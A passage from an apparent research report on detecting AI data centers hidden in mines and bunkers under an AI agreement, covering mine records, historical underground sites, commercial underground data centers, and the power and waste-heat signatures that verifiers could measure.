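Drainage is the only part of a conversion that a gravity survey might detect. Mines below the water table usually flood when the owner stops pumping, and a concealer would have to empty them again. Old workings are often much larger than the example hall, so draining them could change gravity by several times the figure in the table. However, the verifier would need a survey from before the pumping, and looking for the water where it comes out would be cheaper.

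Without an earlier survey, the verifier would have to compare the measured gravity with the mine's plans, which are rarely accurate enough. If a mine of a million cubic metres is 10% larger than its plan, the unrecorded volume is as big as the whole example site. In an old mining district, an unexpected void may also be an unrecorded working.

Vibration is more useful than gravity for detecting a data center in an existing mine. A closed mine should contain no running machinery except perhaps drainage pumps, so a steady tone from one is more suspicious than the same tone from a factory. A working mine offers the same cover as a factory and also accounts for trucks and fresh spoil, but its miners, suppliers and safety inspectors might notice a data center.

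### How many mines a verifier would have to check

Britain has some of the best mine records. The Mining Remediation Authority's *Coal Mine Entry* counts more than 175,000 known entries to coal mines in the UK, which are the shafts and tunnels leading into the workings. One mine can have several entries, so there are fewer mines than entries. The agency, called the Coal Authority until November 2024, also keeps about 120,000 plans showing where miners removed coal, according to the Coal Authority's *Mine entries dataset user guide*.

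Even these records have large gaps. British coal mining goes back to the 13th century, but until 1872 owners did not have to deposit plans when they abandoned a mine. The Coal Authority also warns that some features were never drawn on a plan, others disappeared from the records when collieries merged, and many plans have faded or become distorted. The British Geological Survey's *Non-coal mining plans* describes a catalogue that is incomplete and still growing.

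American records are patchier. GAO's *Abandoned Hardrock Mines* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found at least 140,000 abandoned mine features in the databases of four federal agencies. Officials estimated that there could be more than 390,000 others on federal land, which would mean the databases contain only about a quarter of the total. A "feature" can be a tunnel or a shaft, but also an open pit, a building or a pile of waste. The agencies don't share a definition of a mine, and the figures exclude coal mines. The US Geological Survey is compiling a national inventory, but according to USGS's *USMIN*, no comprehensive one exists yet.

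China, which has a large share of the world's AI computing, will have an estimated 15,000 closed coal mines by 2030, with about 9 billion cubic metres of abandoned underground space. That averages 600,000 cubic metres per mine, enough for six example sites, although much of the space is probably in low, narrow or partly collapsed workings.

Gaps in mine records matter less for large data centers than the number of unrecorded mines suggests. Most of the unrecorded British mines were dug before 1872, largely by hand, and have narrow passages. A hall that trucks can enter is more likely to be in a mechanised 20th-century mine, which had an owner, a licence, a workforce and usually a railway or a good road.

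A bigger problem is that the state hiding the data center may control the mine records and could remove a mine from them before handing them over. A verifier would want independent sources, such as old geological maps, the archives of foreign mining companies and satellite images from when the mine was still working. Military bunkers are even harder to identify, because governments often keep them off public lists. Sepp wrote in 2000 that since the Gulf War several states had put considerable effort into turning caves and abandoned mines into bunkers.

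### Why most mines are unsuitable

Most entries on such a list could never hold a 100 MW data center. The first obstacle is often the roof. In longwall coal mining, a common method, miners let the roof fall in behind them as they advance, so no hall remains. Mines in strong limestone, granite or salt are better candidates because the rock can support itself. Even so, a MITRE Corporation study that Sepp cites recommended that chambers at great depth be no more than about 12 metres wide and 14 metres high. The example site would need 600 metres of chamber that size.

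Water is a problem in mines mainly because it keeps flowing in. Lifting 100 litres a second from 300 metres down takes about 0.3 MW before pump losses, which is trivial for a 100 MW site. But it brings 8,600 cubic metres of water to the surface every day, and somebody may notice the discharge.

Abandoned mines can also contain deadly concentrations of carbon monoxide and methane, which GAO lists among the main dangers to people who explore them. Methane is explosive at about 5% to 15% of the air, so a gassy mine needs strong ventilation before anyone installs electrical equipment. Humidity damages electronics through condensation and corrosion. Salt mines can be very dry, but salt absorbs water from the air once the relative humidity exceeds about 75%, and the resulting brine corrodes metal quickly. Some mines avoid these problems, and frozen-food companies have used them as warehouses for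 decades because the air is dry and the temperature barely changes.

Equipment has to fit through the entrance. Sepp considers a tunnel 16 feet across reasonable because nearly all construction machinery is under 15 feet high and no more than 8 feet wide so that it can travel on public roads. Many old shafts and tunnels are much narrower. A server rack would fit through some of them, but a large transformer would not.

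The mine also needs a nearby power line that can carry 100 MW, and a river, a body of mine water or enough open air to absorb the heat. Mines that closed decades ago may have lost their grid connection, and a new high-voltage line across open country is easy to see from above.

Together these constraints can shorten the list considerably. Suppose a country has 10,000 disused mines and seven constraints apply: roof, water, gas, humidity, access, power and heat. If each one independently ruled out half the mines, 78 would remain. If each ruled out only a third, 585 would remain. Both rates are guesses, and the constraints aren't independent, since a mine with a good road is more likely to have a good power supply. More mines would remain than calculated here, but probably few enough for a verifier to look at each one in satellite images.

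A concealer can overcome some constraints by bolting the roof, draining the workings or widening the entrance. But each of these changes creates some of the spoil, traffic and noise that reuse is meant to avoid, so the mines that need the least work deserve the most attention.

### German factories in the Second World War

Germany moved factories into mines and tunnels on a large scale after Allied bombing intensified in 1943. The best-known case is the V-2 rocket. British bombers attacked the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, and the government moved production to tunnels under the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen. A state company had been digging these tunnels since 1936 to store fuel, in an area with an existing anhydrite mine. The first rockets left the new factory, known as Mittelwerk, about four months after the raid.

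That speed depended on forced labour as well as the existing tunnels. Concentration-camp prisoners finished the excavation and then assembled the rockets. About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps, and about 20,000 of them died. Mittelwerk produced nearly 6,000 rockets before American troops captured it in April 1945.

The tunnels protected the factory better than they hid it. Allied intelligence learned of Mittelwerk in 1944 from prisoners of war and aerial photographs, without using geophysics, but bombing never stopped production there. Daimler-Benz also moved aircraft-engine production in 1944 from Genshagen, near Berlin, to a gypsum mine at Obrigheim in south-western Germany, where it continued until the last weeks of the war.

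A data center would be easier to keep secret than the Mittelwerk rocket factory in one respect, because it needs far fewer workers and ships nothing out. Mittelwerk had thousands of prisoners and a constant flow of parts and finished rockets.

### Kumchang-ri, an empty cavern

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. A new reactor there would have broken North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines under construction as early as 1989. Suspicion grew when analysts found that the military crew at the site had also built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and when the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor. NTI's account doesn't mention any geophysical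 evidence.

FAS's *Kumchangni* puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, four times that of the example site, and cites South Korean reports of an artificial lake surrounded by a 3,000-volt fence. In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition lawmaker, claimed that the site would hold reactors and a reprocessing plant and help North Korea make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year.

Negotiating access to the site took months. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that an American delegation left Pyongyang in November 1998 without acceptable terms. North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let inspectors in. It later accepted food aid instead, and received 600,000 tons after the inspection, according to NTI.

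Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), which reproduces the US government's findings, says they measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed the tunnels several times by routes they chose. Almost all of the tunnels were bare rock, and nothing suggested that anyone had ever installed equipment. The government concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor in its current form and poorly designed for reprocessing. According to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000), a second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels still unfinished and empty.

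The photographs, the soil and the construction crew had correctly indicated a very large cavern, but the theory about its purpose was wrong, or at least premature. A spokesman quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) said that construction had not reached the stage where relevant equipment would be expected. A gravity survey would not have settled the question, because the cavern would have produced almost the same large signal with or without a reactor.

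The inspections also left an empty cavern that the United States had cleared. The 1999 report acknowledged that the site could support a nuclear facility later "with substantial modifications". Under an AI agreement, a cavern like that would be an obvious candidate for reuse, because its spoil heap would already be explained and converting it would need no major digging. Inspectors who find an empty mine therefore need to return, or leave something that would detect a change, such as a seal on the entrance or a geophone.

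A delay before inspection also gives a concealer time to remove equipment. The delegation left Pyongyang about six months before the inspectors arrived. In that time, a concealer could remove 10,000 tonnes of equipment with about three 20-tonne lorry loads a day. Making a furnished hall look like bare rock again would be much harder, and a mine with a new concrete floor and cable trays would look suspicious even without the servers.

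### New digging in Iran

Recent tunnelling at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran shows what analysts can learn when a state digs instead of reusing a mine or bunker. The mountain is just south of the Natanz enrichment plant, one of the most closely watched places in the world. The Institute for Science and International Security has monitored the site since construction began in late 2020, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*.

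By 2023, analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had used satellite images to identify four entrances to the facility, two on each side of the mountain. They estimated from the size of the spoil heaps and other satellite data that it was 80 to 100 metres deep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023). Albright and colleagues noticed a steady flow of water from one entrance and suggested that unexpected geology had delayed work there. Reusing an old mine would deny analysts the fresh spoil they used to estimate depth.

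The purpose of the site is still disputed. Iran said the tunnels would replace a centrifuge workshop damaged by an explosion in July 2020, but outside experts think they are big enough for uranium enrichment as well. The UN's nuclear inspectors have never had access to it, as Gambrell (2026) reports in *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*.

Analysts have even disagreed about how busy the site is. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that the Washington Post and PBS found increased construction after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Albright and colleagues, who looked at images up to September, saw work continuing much as before the war.

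*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction that year than at any earlier point. Crews had paved roads, hardened the entrances and flattened or removed spoil. Analysts had nearly six years of images by then but still could not say what was in the tunnels. Bermudez and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute a reported Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

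A newer site near Behjatabad, about halfway between Natanz and Isfahan, attracted much less attention at first. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, credits a Twitter user with identifying it and dates the start of construction to January 2026. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that the Institute for Science and International Security dates the first visible work to December 2025. Public reports appeared only in November 2026, about eleven months after that first visible work. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner, but the delay suggests that even conspicuous digging can go unreported for most of a year when nobody is watching the site.

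Once analysts knew where to look, they could reconstruct the work from old images. Lair found new roads, spoil heaps and a small area with earth banks where explosives were probably stored. Iranian crews had started tunnelling into the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. The rock from those tunnels was red, while the rock from the later ones was grey and gold, so Lair suspects that the crews ran into poor ground. Lair estimates from the shape of the mountain that the tunnels could be 150 to 200 metres deep or more.

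None of these accounts mentions a role for geophysical instruments. The purpose of Behjatabad is also uncertain. Lair thinks it is probably a missile base because its entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases, but is waiting to see whether garages and missile-checking buildings appear outside. The Institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". A data center would instead need a large power supply and a way to get rid of heat, so a verifier could watch for those.

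Iran has also reused an older tunnel complex a short distance from the new tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain. Albright and colleagues report that the complex dates from 2007 and lay dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly reactivated it from about 2020. Analysts had no large new spoil heap to measure, but they noticed changes at the entrances: security buildings, movable roadblocks, an extension with alcoves and, after the June 2025 strikes, thick concrete slabs covered with soil.

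Those changes showed that Iran valued the tunnels but did not reveal what it kept there. Albright and colleagues could not determine whether Iran had moved enriched uranium or equipment inside before the American attack on 22 June. The most suggestive image, taken four days earlier, shows one truck leaving the area at about nine in the morning.

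## What known data centers in mines and bunkers show

Companies already run data centers in mines, bunkers and tunnels. At five well-documented sites, rock hides the servers, but each site still has something at the surface, such as a grid connection, a chiller plant or a row of large entrances. The main reference site, Lefdal, runs at about 40 MW, less than half of what the example site would draw.

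### Five sites

Lefdal Mine Datacenter fills part of a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a trade-press report, puts the halls 60 metres below sea level and 700 metres into the mountain. Neither figure is the thickness of the rock overhead. The mine has 75 halls with 120,000 square metres of floor space, according to DCD. In 2023 a connection to the regional 132 kV grid raised the available power from 20 MW to 80 MW.

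The site uses less power than it could. It ran 10 MW when an investment fund bought a majority stake in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*. 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, reported 37 MW in operation on one of the mine's six levels. In July, 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), a filing with Norway's competition authority, listed about 40 MW online and another 40 MW under construction. DCD's figure of 80 MW in use probably means reserved capacity. Lefdal hopes for 120 MW in 2027 and eventually 200 MW, according to Ground News' *Need More Power to Grow* (2026). DCD reports hopes for a further 200 MW on a fourth level.

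Pionen is far smaller. It occupies a 1943 civil-defence shelter under 30 metres of granite in central Stockholm (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). The internet provider Bahnhof opened it as a data center in 2008. Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists 0.8 MW of power and 1,100 square metres of floor space, including 500 for servers. Two diesel engines made for submarines supply backup power.

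The Intacture data center in the Italian Dolomites opened in June 2026 in a mine that still produces dolomite. Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026) gives a depth of about 100 metres and a capacity of 6 MW. The operator dug new space for it, including two tunnels 170 metres long, 12 metres wide and 7 metres high.

In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center 220 feet (67 metres) down in a former limestone mine. Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* gives its capacity as 15.5 MW. A 35-acre (14-hectare) underground lake cools the data center.

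The Chinese company Tencent put part of a data center inside a hill in Guizhou province. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports room for 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in the tunnels. At 300 to 500 watts each, those 50,000 would draw 15 to 25 MW. The tunnels are partly natural caves and partly newly dug, according to DCD, and reportedly meet the highest Chinese standards for air-raid shelters.

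| Site | Depth | Floor area | Power | Cooling | Visible or measurable outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal | 60 m below sea level, 700 m into the mountain | 120,000 m² | 40 MW running, 80 MW available | Fjord water at 8 °C | Entrance by the fjord, 132 kV connection, seawater intake and outlet |
| Pionen | 30 m | 1,100 m² | 0.8 MW | Outside air and chillers, with heat sold to the city | Street entrance, hilltop air shaft, at first a plume of steam |
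| Intacture | 100 m | 4,100 m² in the two tunnels | 6 MW | No compressors needed for about 75% of the year | Office building, shaft, mine traffic |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers | 67 m | 31,000 m² | 15.5 MW | Underground lake at 14 °C, plus chillers | Chiller plant on the surface, entrance road |
| Tencent, Guizhou | Inside a hill 100 m high | 30,000 m² in tunnels | 15 to 25 MW in tunnels (estimate) | — | Five entrances about 15 m high, large surface campus |

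These sites can also be used to check the example site's volume, which is based on 1,000 cubic metres per megawatt. In *The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), Lefdal's chief commercial officer describes data halls with three floors, each 4 metres high with up to 700 square metres for servers. Each hall holds 10 to 15 MW, which works out to 560 to 840 cubic metres per megawatt, not counting tunnels and transformer halls. Intacture's builders removed 63,000 cubic metres of rock for 6 MW, more than ten times the example's figure per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would need about a million cubic metres and would produce ten times the example site's gravity signal. Someone hiding a data center would probably pack the equipment more tightly, so the example's volume looks low but possible.

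### Interest after the Gulf strikes

The Iranian attack on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 damaged the buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Other data-center operators could therefore expect to become targets, and Miller reports that the strikes prompted the industry to discuss going underground.

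When Lefdal expanded its power supply in 2023, it put the transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain. Andersson, quoted in Datacenter Forum, said this was to keep out intruders and drones. Bahnhof is now turning a Second World War bunker in Gothenburg into a second underground data center.

Brookings warns that hardening data centers is costly and may not protect them against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Destroying the power line that feeds an underground data center would stop it as quickly as one above ground.

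The new interest in underground data centers makes a verifier's job harder. If a dozen Gulf and European companies build underground for protection, a site built for concealment will have an ordinary explanation too.

### Costs and limits

Cost estimates differ by a factor of four or more. The Kansas bunker owner whom Jones interviewed said that building underground costs about twice as much as on the surface. Andersson told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that using the mine cuts Lefdal's construction cost to 40 to 50% of a surface site's. Both have a commercial interest, but they are also describing different work. Lefdal took over large, dry halls with a tunnel that trucks can use, so it didn't have to pay for digging or for much of a building.

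Even the higher estimate wouldn't deter a state that could get the chips. Andersson budgets 9 billion kroner (about $900 million) to build a 100 MW AI data center. Over ten years, the customer would spend 60 billion kroner on two generations of hardware and about 23 billion on everything else, mainly rent and power. If going underground doubled the construction cost and the operator passed on the full increase, the customer's ten-year bill would rise by about 11%.

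The number of people involved is a bigger problem for anyone hiding a data center. Andersson's budget includes about 170 full-time staff to run the site and 4,000 to 5,000 person-years of work to build it. A government could use soldiers or isolate the workers, but it would still have to trust thousands of people.

Building times depend on how much digging remains. Lefdal needs about 12 months from contract to working hall because the space already exists. Intacture took a little over two years, including the excavation. Bahnhof needed about two and a half years for Pionen, twice as long as it had expected, according to an interview with the operator in *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012).

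Suitable places are also hard to find. Before choosing Pionen, Bahnhof's representative looked at about 40 underground spaces, and most were too small, derelict or in use for something else. One in 40 is 2.5%, which is between the earlier calculation's two guesses for the share of disused mines that would pass seven tests (0.8% and 5.9%). The comparison is loose, because Bahnhof needed less than 1 MW and stopped looking once it had a site. According to National Law Review, Pennsylvania has nearly 10,000 abandoned mines, but nobody has built a data center in any of its abandoned underground coal mines (Iron Mountain's mine produced limestone).

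New hardware may be too large or heavy for more of the old mines and bunkers. Andersson told DCD that within three to four years Lefdal expects racks to arrive on skids 3 metres wide, 6 metres long and 3 metres high, weighing 35,000 pounds (16 tonnes). Lefdal is planning wider doors and stronger floors for them. The Pionen shelter was still available partly because its entrance was too narrow even for a car park.

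Expansion is also difficult. Bahnhof filled almost all of Pionen's cabinets within about four years, and its representative said he should have blasted out more space at the start. Lefdal has room to spare, but its power supply limits expansion.

### Lefdal from the outside

From the fjord, little of Lefdal is visible except an entrance in a rock face. Andersson told DCD that no local resident had ever complained about it and that, unlike a big grey building, "we're hidden". Inside the mountain, twelve 7.5 MW heat exchangers transfer the servers' heat to fjord water, so the site needs no cooling towers on top.

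Moving the transformers inside also removed a sign that satellite analysts look for. A substation for 100 MW is a fenced yard full of large equipment, which shows that something nearby uses a lot of electricity. At Lefdal the power enters the mountain through drilled passages at separate points. The 132 kV connection still has to reach the mine, and the grid company knows its size. Lefdal has had it reinforced to carry 200 MW, which a disused olivine mine would not need. With 40 MW flowing, each of its three conductors carries about 175 amperes. If any stretch runs overhead, a verifier could estimate the load from the magnetic field near the line without approaching the mine.

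Vibration would be hard to predict. If a machine in the halls put one milliwatt into the rock, as in the earlier examples, a geophone 700 metres away in similar rock and at a quiet location would record the tone about 25 dB above the noise after 100 seconds of averaging. Spring mounts that removed 28 dB would put the tone just below the noise. The entrance is noisy in practice, because Lefdal usually has three data halls under construction at once and the noise echoes through the mine.

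Cold water makes the site quieter as well as cheaper to run. Fjord water at 8 °C is cold enough to cool the site without compressors, which leaves pumps and fans as the main rotating machines. Lefdal guarantees that cooling and other overheads add no more than 15% to the power the computers use, or 6 MW on top of 40 MW. Someone hiding a data center who chose a site for efficient cooling would also get a lower vibration signature.

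As with any reused mine, a gravity survey of Lefdal would detect the void but not the servers in it. Nearly all the heat goes into the fjord, where a verifier could look for the warm outlet from a boat. Lefdal wants to send some of the warm water to a salmon hatchery. Capacity describes this as already happening, but DCD and HPE (2025) call it a plan.

An observer can learn more from the entrance than from the rock, because the entrance is the only way in and all the staff, servers and building materials pass through it. 3i Group counts about 47 employees and six network providers, and Lefdal expects about 155 employees at 200 MW. The entrance doesn't show where the halls are, however. Capacity's description of the access tunnel implies a length of almost 2 kilometres. The halls are much closer to the entrance than that, but someone who knew only that figure would have to search about 12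 square kilometres, part of it fjord.

### Pionen from the outside

Pionen is shallow enough for most of the instruments to work. The same one-milliwatt machine would shake the ground above it about 25 times as hard as it would from 500 metres down. Even if central Stockholm were nearly as noisy as the global high-noise model, the tone would be roughly 18 dB above the background after 100 seconds. Ground-penetrating radar could also reach the shelter through 30 metres of granite, based on the losses in Korea that Vesecky and colleagues cite.

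Bahnhof enlarged the shelter by blasting out 4,000 cubic metres of rock. If that space were compact, it would lower gravity directly above by up to 80 microgal, more than five times the error of a before-and-after survey using the Singapore method. The old wooden houses and the church on top of the hill would complicate the measurements, but they haven't changed much.

The work was noticeable without a gravimeter. Construction lasted almost two years in a residential district, and the neighbours complained about the dynamite. One blast threw a stone through a car parked outside. The broken rock would have filled about 400 truckloads of the size used earlier, all leaving by the same narrow entrance.

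Alger reports that Bahnhof considered cooling Pionen with boreholes but learned that it would have to drill under several hundred homes, and that the rock would eventually warm up and stop cooling the servers. Bahnhof chose outside air instead, which enters through a ventilation shaft from the hilltop. The earlier formula gives about 29 years for heat to conduct through 30 metres of rock. Pionen has run for 18 years, so a thermal camera pointed at the hill would probably still detect nothing.

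A camera pointed at the entrance would once have been a better way to detect Bahnhof's data center in Stockholm. Fans blew the waste heat out beside the door, where it made a plume of steam, according to *H&M*, a set of case studies from the city's heating company, Stockholm Exergi. Bahnhof now sells the heat to Stockholm Exergi, which uses it to warm homes. All Things Nordic (2026) describes the arrangement as still running. A small site in a city with district heating can therefore lose its most visible thermal signature if the heating company cooperates. But the company pays for the heat, so somebody has to measure and record it.

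Electricity also comes in through the rock from more than one place, and network cables from three. The submarine engines need an exhaust, and Bahnhof presumably has to test them occasionally, when they would be far louder than the pumps. None of these connections would stand out in a city, because the site is under 1 MW and an ordinary office building can use as much power.

### What shows at the other three

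Iron Mountain's data center puts its waste heat into a 14-hectare lake in the mine. Pumps lift the water through heat exchangers and return it warmer, which could help hide the heat because the water never has to leave the mine. The system started in 2013 and expanded in 2015, but the company added a chiller plant on the surface in 2018, according to US Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, which gives reliability and winter efficiency as the reasons. The company's slides in US Department of Energy's *From the Ground Up* (2026) add that the lake has a limited cooling capacity. Even with the lake and only a sixth of the example site's power, the site has cooling equipment that a satellite can see.

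The rock excavated for Intacture was put to use, so digging out 63,000 cubic metres left no unexplained spoil. The surrounding mine also contains cold stores that hold more than 40,000 tonnes of apples a year, according to *Engineers Versus Peasants?* (Orlandi, 2025). Cold stores need refrigeration, power and trucks, so they could explain some of the tones and traffic detected from outside a data center. But they also bring in farm workers and drivers who might notice a data center.

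The dispute at Intacture was over its surface buildings, for which the developer wanted about 17,000 square metres of woodland that belonged to the residents of two hamlets. Around 50 residents started a legal process to stop the sale. Their appeal failed, but in May 2024 the developer gave up the land and moved the buildings to private plots. Some residents also suspected that the local authorities were concealing the project's noise, electromagnetic pollution and water use. Orlandi gathered this from public meetings and about a dozen interviews before the data center was running.

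Intacture's stated depth may also overstate how much rock covers it. Gpi's *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from an Intacture shareholder, puts the server rooms 100 metres underground but says the shaft connecting them to the surface offices is 40 metres deep. If both figures are right, the rooms are much closer to the surface at the offices than under the mountain, and a geophone beside the offices would pick up more vibration than one above the deepest part.

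Tencent's site relies least on rock. The tunnels provide only 30,000 square metres on a campus of 470,000, and most of the servers are outside them. Xinhua says the green-covered site looks like natural caves from a distance. The South China Morning Post describes five entrances in one side of the hill, each about 15 metres high and divided into two floors. The hill is only 100 metres high, so there cannot be much more than 100 metres of rock between the servers and a sensor on top.

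### Advertised sites and missing measurements

All five operators publicise their sites. Bahnhof invites companies and universities to visit, and Chinese state television has broadcast the construction of Tencent's tunnels. The operators wanted security, cheap cooling or attention, and nobody designed the sites to escape detection, so the sites' signatures are those of unconcealed underground data centers. An owner who wanted to hide a data center could make it harder to detect, for example by isolating the pumps' vibration or spreading the heat over several outlets.

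The sample is also biased towards sites that are easy to find. Miller notes that countries at war have moved command systems underground and that little public information exists about them. A well-hidden data center would not appear in an industry directory, so the visible equipment at these five sites does not prove that every underground site is as easy to see.

None of these accounts mentions a geophysical survey of a working underground data center from outside. The closest example is the measuring equipment that Bahnhof put on buildings above Pionen to check whether blasting damaged them. Alger does not give the readings, which would in any case be of vibration from the blasting rather than from pumps. The vibration figures for Lefdal and Pionen are therefore calculated from an assumed source of one milliwatt. A few weeks of recordings above Pionen or Boyers, made with the operator's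 help, would replace that assumption with a measured value.

### Scale compared with frontier AI

The most advanced AI data centers are much larger than any of these underground sites. Brookings says that large AI data centers often need power on the scale of gigawatts, and one gigawatt is 25 times what Lefdal uses now. A contractor is building three surface halls near Narvik for Nscale, with a combined 100 MW, due for completion in 2027 (Fenstad 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*). Nscale has also applied for 1 GW at another Norwegian site. Lefdal's full capacity of 80 MW is about 2% of the data-center capacity that Norway has allocated.

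The table converts each site's power into H100-equivalents at the two Norwegian densities from Epoch AI, as if AI hardware used all of it.

| Power | At CoreWeave Norway's density | At Narvik's projected density |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen, 0.8 MW | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Intacture, 6 MW | 7,300 | 17,000 |
| Iron Mountain, 15.5 MW | 19,000 | 45,000 |
| Lefdal now, 40 MW | 48,000 | 115,000 |
| Lefdal as planned, 200 MW | 242,000 | 576,000 |
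| A 1 GW surface site | 1.2 million | 2.9 million |

Pionen could not hold a frontier training cluster, though it could hold part of one split across many sites. Lefdal alone could be a serious breach of an agreement. Its current power use would support more than 100,000 H100-equivalents with the hardware projected for Narvik, and its planned expansion would make it twice the size of the example site. Commercial operators have therefore already solved the engineering problems of running a large cluster underground.

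The chips at an advertised site may still be uncounted. Lefdal's best-known machine is Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, which has 304 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to HPE. It draws 219 kW, according to DCD, or about half a percent of the site's load. Other customers use the rest. 3i Group describes them only by type, including AI developers training large language models.

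## Power and waste heat, which depth does not remove

Because nearly all of a data center's electricity turns into heat, the example site has to bring in 100 MW of power and get rid of 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, whether it is 50 metres down or 500. Conduction through the overburden removes almost none of the heat, so the site needs outlets at the surface or a very large underground heat store.

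### How much water or air the heat needs

The flow needed to carry heat away is

V = Q / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where Q is the heat in watts, ρ the density of the water or air, c its specific heat capacity, and ΔT the temperature rise. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 million joules, compared with 1,200 for a cubic metre of air. The storage rows in the table use the same heat capacities to find the volume that would hold a year's output.

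| Where the heat goes | Temperature rise | Amount for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| River, lake or sea water | 10 °C | 2.4 m³ a second |
| Outside air | 15 °C | 5,500 m³ a second |
| Evaporation in cooling towers | – | 43 litres of water a second, lost as vapour |
| Rock | 20 °C | 74 million m³ for each year of operation |
| Water in flooded mines | 20 °C | 38 million m³ for each year of operation |

The water would fit through a single pipe 1.2 metres across, but the air would not fit through any ordinary mine. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear-waste repository 655 metres underground in New Mexico, used to circulate about 200 cubic metres of air a second, according to its *Ventilation* page. The example site would need 27 times as much. At 10 metres a second, that air would need about 550 square metres of intake openings and the same area of exhaust openings. Each set would equal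 eleven or twelve tunnels the size of the Iranian entrances described earlier. A deep site this large would therefore almost have to bring its heat to the surface in water, even if it then released that heat into the air.

Cooling towers use much less water because evaporation absorbs so much heat, but they turn about 3,700 tonnes of water into vapour every day. In the 1940s, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov urged building the Mayak plutonium complex beside a lake because steam from cooling towers would reveal it, according to a letter quoted by Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016) in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor*.

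### Storing the heat in rock and groundwater

A year's heat from the example site would warm a cube of limestone 420 metres on a side, about 740 times the volume of the hall, by 20 °C. The rock would also absorb the heat slowly, because heat spreads only about 6 metres from a warm wall in a year. If the hall's walls were 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, the rock would absorb about as much heat in a year as the site produces in a day or two.

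Carrying heat to the rest of the cube would take a network of pipes. With boreholes 10 metres apart, that means about 740 kilometres of drilling, and the site would need another cube the next year. The warm rock would also expand. At a typical expansion of one part in 100,000 per degree, a cube centred 500 metres down would raise the ground above it by roughly 2 centimetres. Kim and colleagues report that satellite radar can measure height changes of a millimetre in dry places, so storing the heat in rock would create a new signature.

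Military engineers store heat underground in reservoirs of water or ice, but only to keep a bunker running while it is sealed during an attack. A reservoir as large as the example hall would warm by 20 °C in 23 hours.

Groundwater can carry heat away as well as store it. Kim and colleagues studied how a small secret reactor could draw cool water from one well and return it, heated, through another. To keep the warm water from reaching the intake, the wells have to be at least this far apart:

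L = 2V / (π × b × K × I)

Here V is the flow, b the thickness of the water-bearing layer, K how easily water passes through it, and I the slope that drives the natural flow. For a 30 MW reactor that heats its water by 70 °C, the distance is about 6.5 kilometres in typical ground, but 500 metres where water flows unusually easily.

Chips cannot heat water to the 90 °C assumed for the reactor. If the example site warmed groundwater by 20 °C, it would need nearly 12 times the reactor's flow, and the wells would have to be 76 kilometres apart in typical ground, or almost 6 kilometres in the favourable case. Several pairs of wells could share the flow, but that would require more drilling and wellheads. Kim and colleagues call their study preliminary and know of no confirmed reactor that works this way.

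### Flooded mines as a heat sink

Water moves far more freely through old mine workings than through most rock. *Geological factors in the sustainable management of mine water heating* (Monaghan, Adams and colleagues, 2024) concludes that moving water transfers most of the heat in flooded coal mines. Most existing schemes take heat out to warm buildings, whereas a data center would put heat in, but the flow of water limits how much heat the mine can supply or absorb.

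Britain's largest mine-water heat scheme, in Gateshead, opened in March 2023. It pumps 70 to 140 litres of 15.5 °C water a second from 150 metres down and supplies up to 6.1 MW of heat. The flow of mine water sets that limit, according to Bridgend County Borough Council's *Gateshead Mine Water Project*. The example site would need 2.4 cubic metres a second, 17 times Gateshead's highest flow. The difference in annual heat is larger still, because Gateshead runs for about 2,500 hours a year at half capacity and yields 7.6 GWh, while the example site would produce 876 GWh.

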